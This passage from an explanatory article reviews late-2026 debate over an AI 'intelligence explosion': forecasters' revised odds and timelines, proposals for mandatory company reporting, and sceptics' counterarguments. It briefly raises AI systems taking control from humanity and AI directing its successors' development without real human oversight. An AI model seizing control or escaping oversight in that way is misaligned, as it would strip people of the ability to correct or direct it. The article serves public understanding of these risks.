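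They judge that AI's contribution to research is still too small to set off an explosion but is probably getting close. They cite Cunningham and colleagues, whose answer depends heavily on which estimate of algorithmic progress is right. Eth and Davidson, who built some of the models discussed earlier, are also co-authors. The paper therefore shows that prominent people with different employers take the argument seriously, but it adds little independent evidence. Pachocki and Clark know more than outsiders about what their companies' models can do, and their companies benefit if investors expect rapid progress. But the paper also calls for policymakers to consider compulsory reporting, which would constrain those companies.

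Governments and auditors would receive data on how far AI has automated research and how fast algorithms are improving. Chan and colleagues also want them to see how much a company is slowed by chips, data, long training runs and the tasks humans still do, to help them judge whether an explosion is likely. Companies would also report how they decide to give AI more research work, who oversees it and what goes wrong. Since an explosion could outpace normal lawmaking, governments would prepare measures early and activate them as evidence appears. That would shorten R, the time they need to respond, as well as L.

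### How forecasts changed in November 2026

Paul Christiano was long the leading defender of gradual progress, but Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* noted that he saw about a one-in-three chance of a fast takeoff. He now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In lectures in Toronto that began on 9 November, speaking for himself, he said AI systems might take control from humanity within three years.

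Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) gives an OpenAI board member's revised odds of sustained acceleration and his September estimate for a catastrophic loss of control. The AI Futures Project changed its forecast dates in April and again in November.

| Forecaster | Event | Earlier forecast | Later forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | AI progress keeps accelerating | 50%, September | About two thirds, November |
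| Christiano | Loss of control within a year | 4%, September | Nearer 10% than 1%, November |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | AI that a company would keep in preference to all its human programmers | Late 2029 | Mid-2028, April |
| Eli Lifland, AI Futures Project | AI that can take over AI research | About 2030 | 2027, November |

The dates are medians, meaning that the forecaster thinks the event is as likely to come before that date as after it.

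*On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (thezvi, 2026) summarises an interview in which Christiano gave AI's performance on research tasks in mathematics and computer science and METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled as his two main reasons. He also put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers don't slow down. In his second lecture, he cited a test of freelance jobs that take people about ten hours. AI completed fewer than 2 per cent of them acceptably a year ago and now completes about 40 per cent.

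In BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), the board member asked what would happen if AI advanced machine learning as quickly as mathematics, where he thinks it achieved more in October than people had in the previous decade. He acknowledged that machine learning is messier and depends more on computing power, but said companies are also investing far more in automating it. The need for computing power may be the most important difference, because testing a training method may take a large run, while checking a proof takes little computing power.

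In the lecture transcript he published with Wiblin, Christiano warns against taking the numbers too literally. He says there is no quantitative model to consult and no set of similar events to count, so any figure is "an expression of someone's subjective opinion".

In its November update, quoted by thezvi, the AI Futures Project says AI that can take over AI research will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. Its forecasters put the chance of AI that could automate all white-collar work before 2028 at between 35 and 65 per cent. Kokotajlo had given only about a 4 per cent chance to the acceleration that benchmarks have since shown. The group had already moved its forecasts earlier in April, in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), but it names METR's report as the biggest single influence on the November change.

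Because several forecasters relied on the same report, their revisions are not independent. Christiano's change from 50 per cent to two thirds moved his odds from 1:1 to 2:1. That is correct if the new evidence was twice as likely in a world where acceleration continues as in one where it doesn't. Three separate findings of that strength would justify odds of 8:1, or 89 per cent. But if three forecasters respond to the same finding, the odds should still be 2:1.

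Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes a small, close-knit community in which many premises remain contested, and mentions that Christiano and Cotra are married. Even in this community, most people think the extreme risks are more likely to be years away than months. According to Infobae, Gizmodo noted that some safety organisations raise money and benefit from a sense of urgency, but considered it cynical to explain the warnings by that alone. thezvi, who also expects rapid progress, puts the chance of AI taking over AI research in 2027 at somewhat below half. He thinks forecasters who changed their minds over METR's report should have done so months earlier, because the report mostly confirmed what the companies had been saying.

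### The case for gradual change

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is a "normal technology", whose effects depend on how people and institutions adopt it. In a July talk, published in AI as Normal Technology as *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan said this view is correct "unless and until" a discontinuity occurs, for example through recursive self-improvement. He forecasts gradual change but takes that possibility seriously. He also argued that no laboratory milestone could suddenly put everyone out of work.

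That argument is strong for jobs in hospitals or law firms, which have their own rules and habits. It is weaker for AI research, because a developer can give its own staff a new model immediately, without waiting for customers or regulators. Narayanan pointed out that AI researchers and software engineers are having to adapt before most other professions.

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, published in September, Naam estimates that the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues' central figures imply that less than a doubling would be enough. Naam still expects AI to advance faster than nearly any other technology. He concedes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same.

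If Naam is also right that the research tasks AI can handle in practice are much shorter than forecasts assumed, then forecasters have underestimated AI's test scores and overestimated its ability to do real work.

Other sceptics question METR's evidence. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, by Dean Ball, who recently joined OpenAI, mentions David Holtz of OpenAI and Seb Krier of Google DeepMind. It describes the objections that Anthropic's redactions leave the public report without enough empirical rigour, and that the company's spending on computing power has grown even faster than its capabilities. METR found no faster growth in training compute, but a company can also spend more on experiments and on running AI agents. Holtz, Krier and Ball all work for AI developers, which would bear much of the cost of a slowdown, so there are financial interests on both sides.

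Ball thinks AI should never control the development of its successors without real human oversight. But he considers this a narrow risk, and he worries that fear of it will lead governments to restrict ordinary uses of AI in AI research, which have a long history. Outsiders would find this distinction hard to apply, because a company could move gradually from ordinary uses to letting AI control development without real oversight.

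Sarma and colleagues propose a test that could settle part of the disagreement. If AI substantially automates more than half of AI research, people who expect slow progress should reconsider their assumptions. Anthropic's index stood at 26 per cent in August, but the company rates itself. Outsiders would learn that the index had passed 50 per cent only if Anthropic told them.
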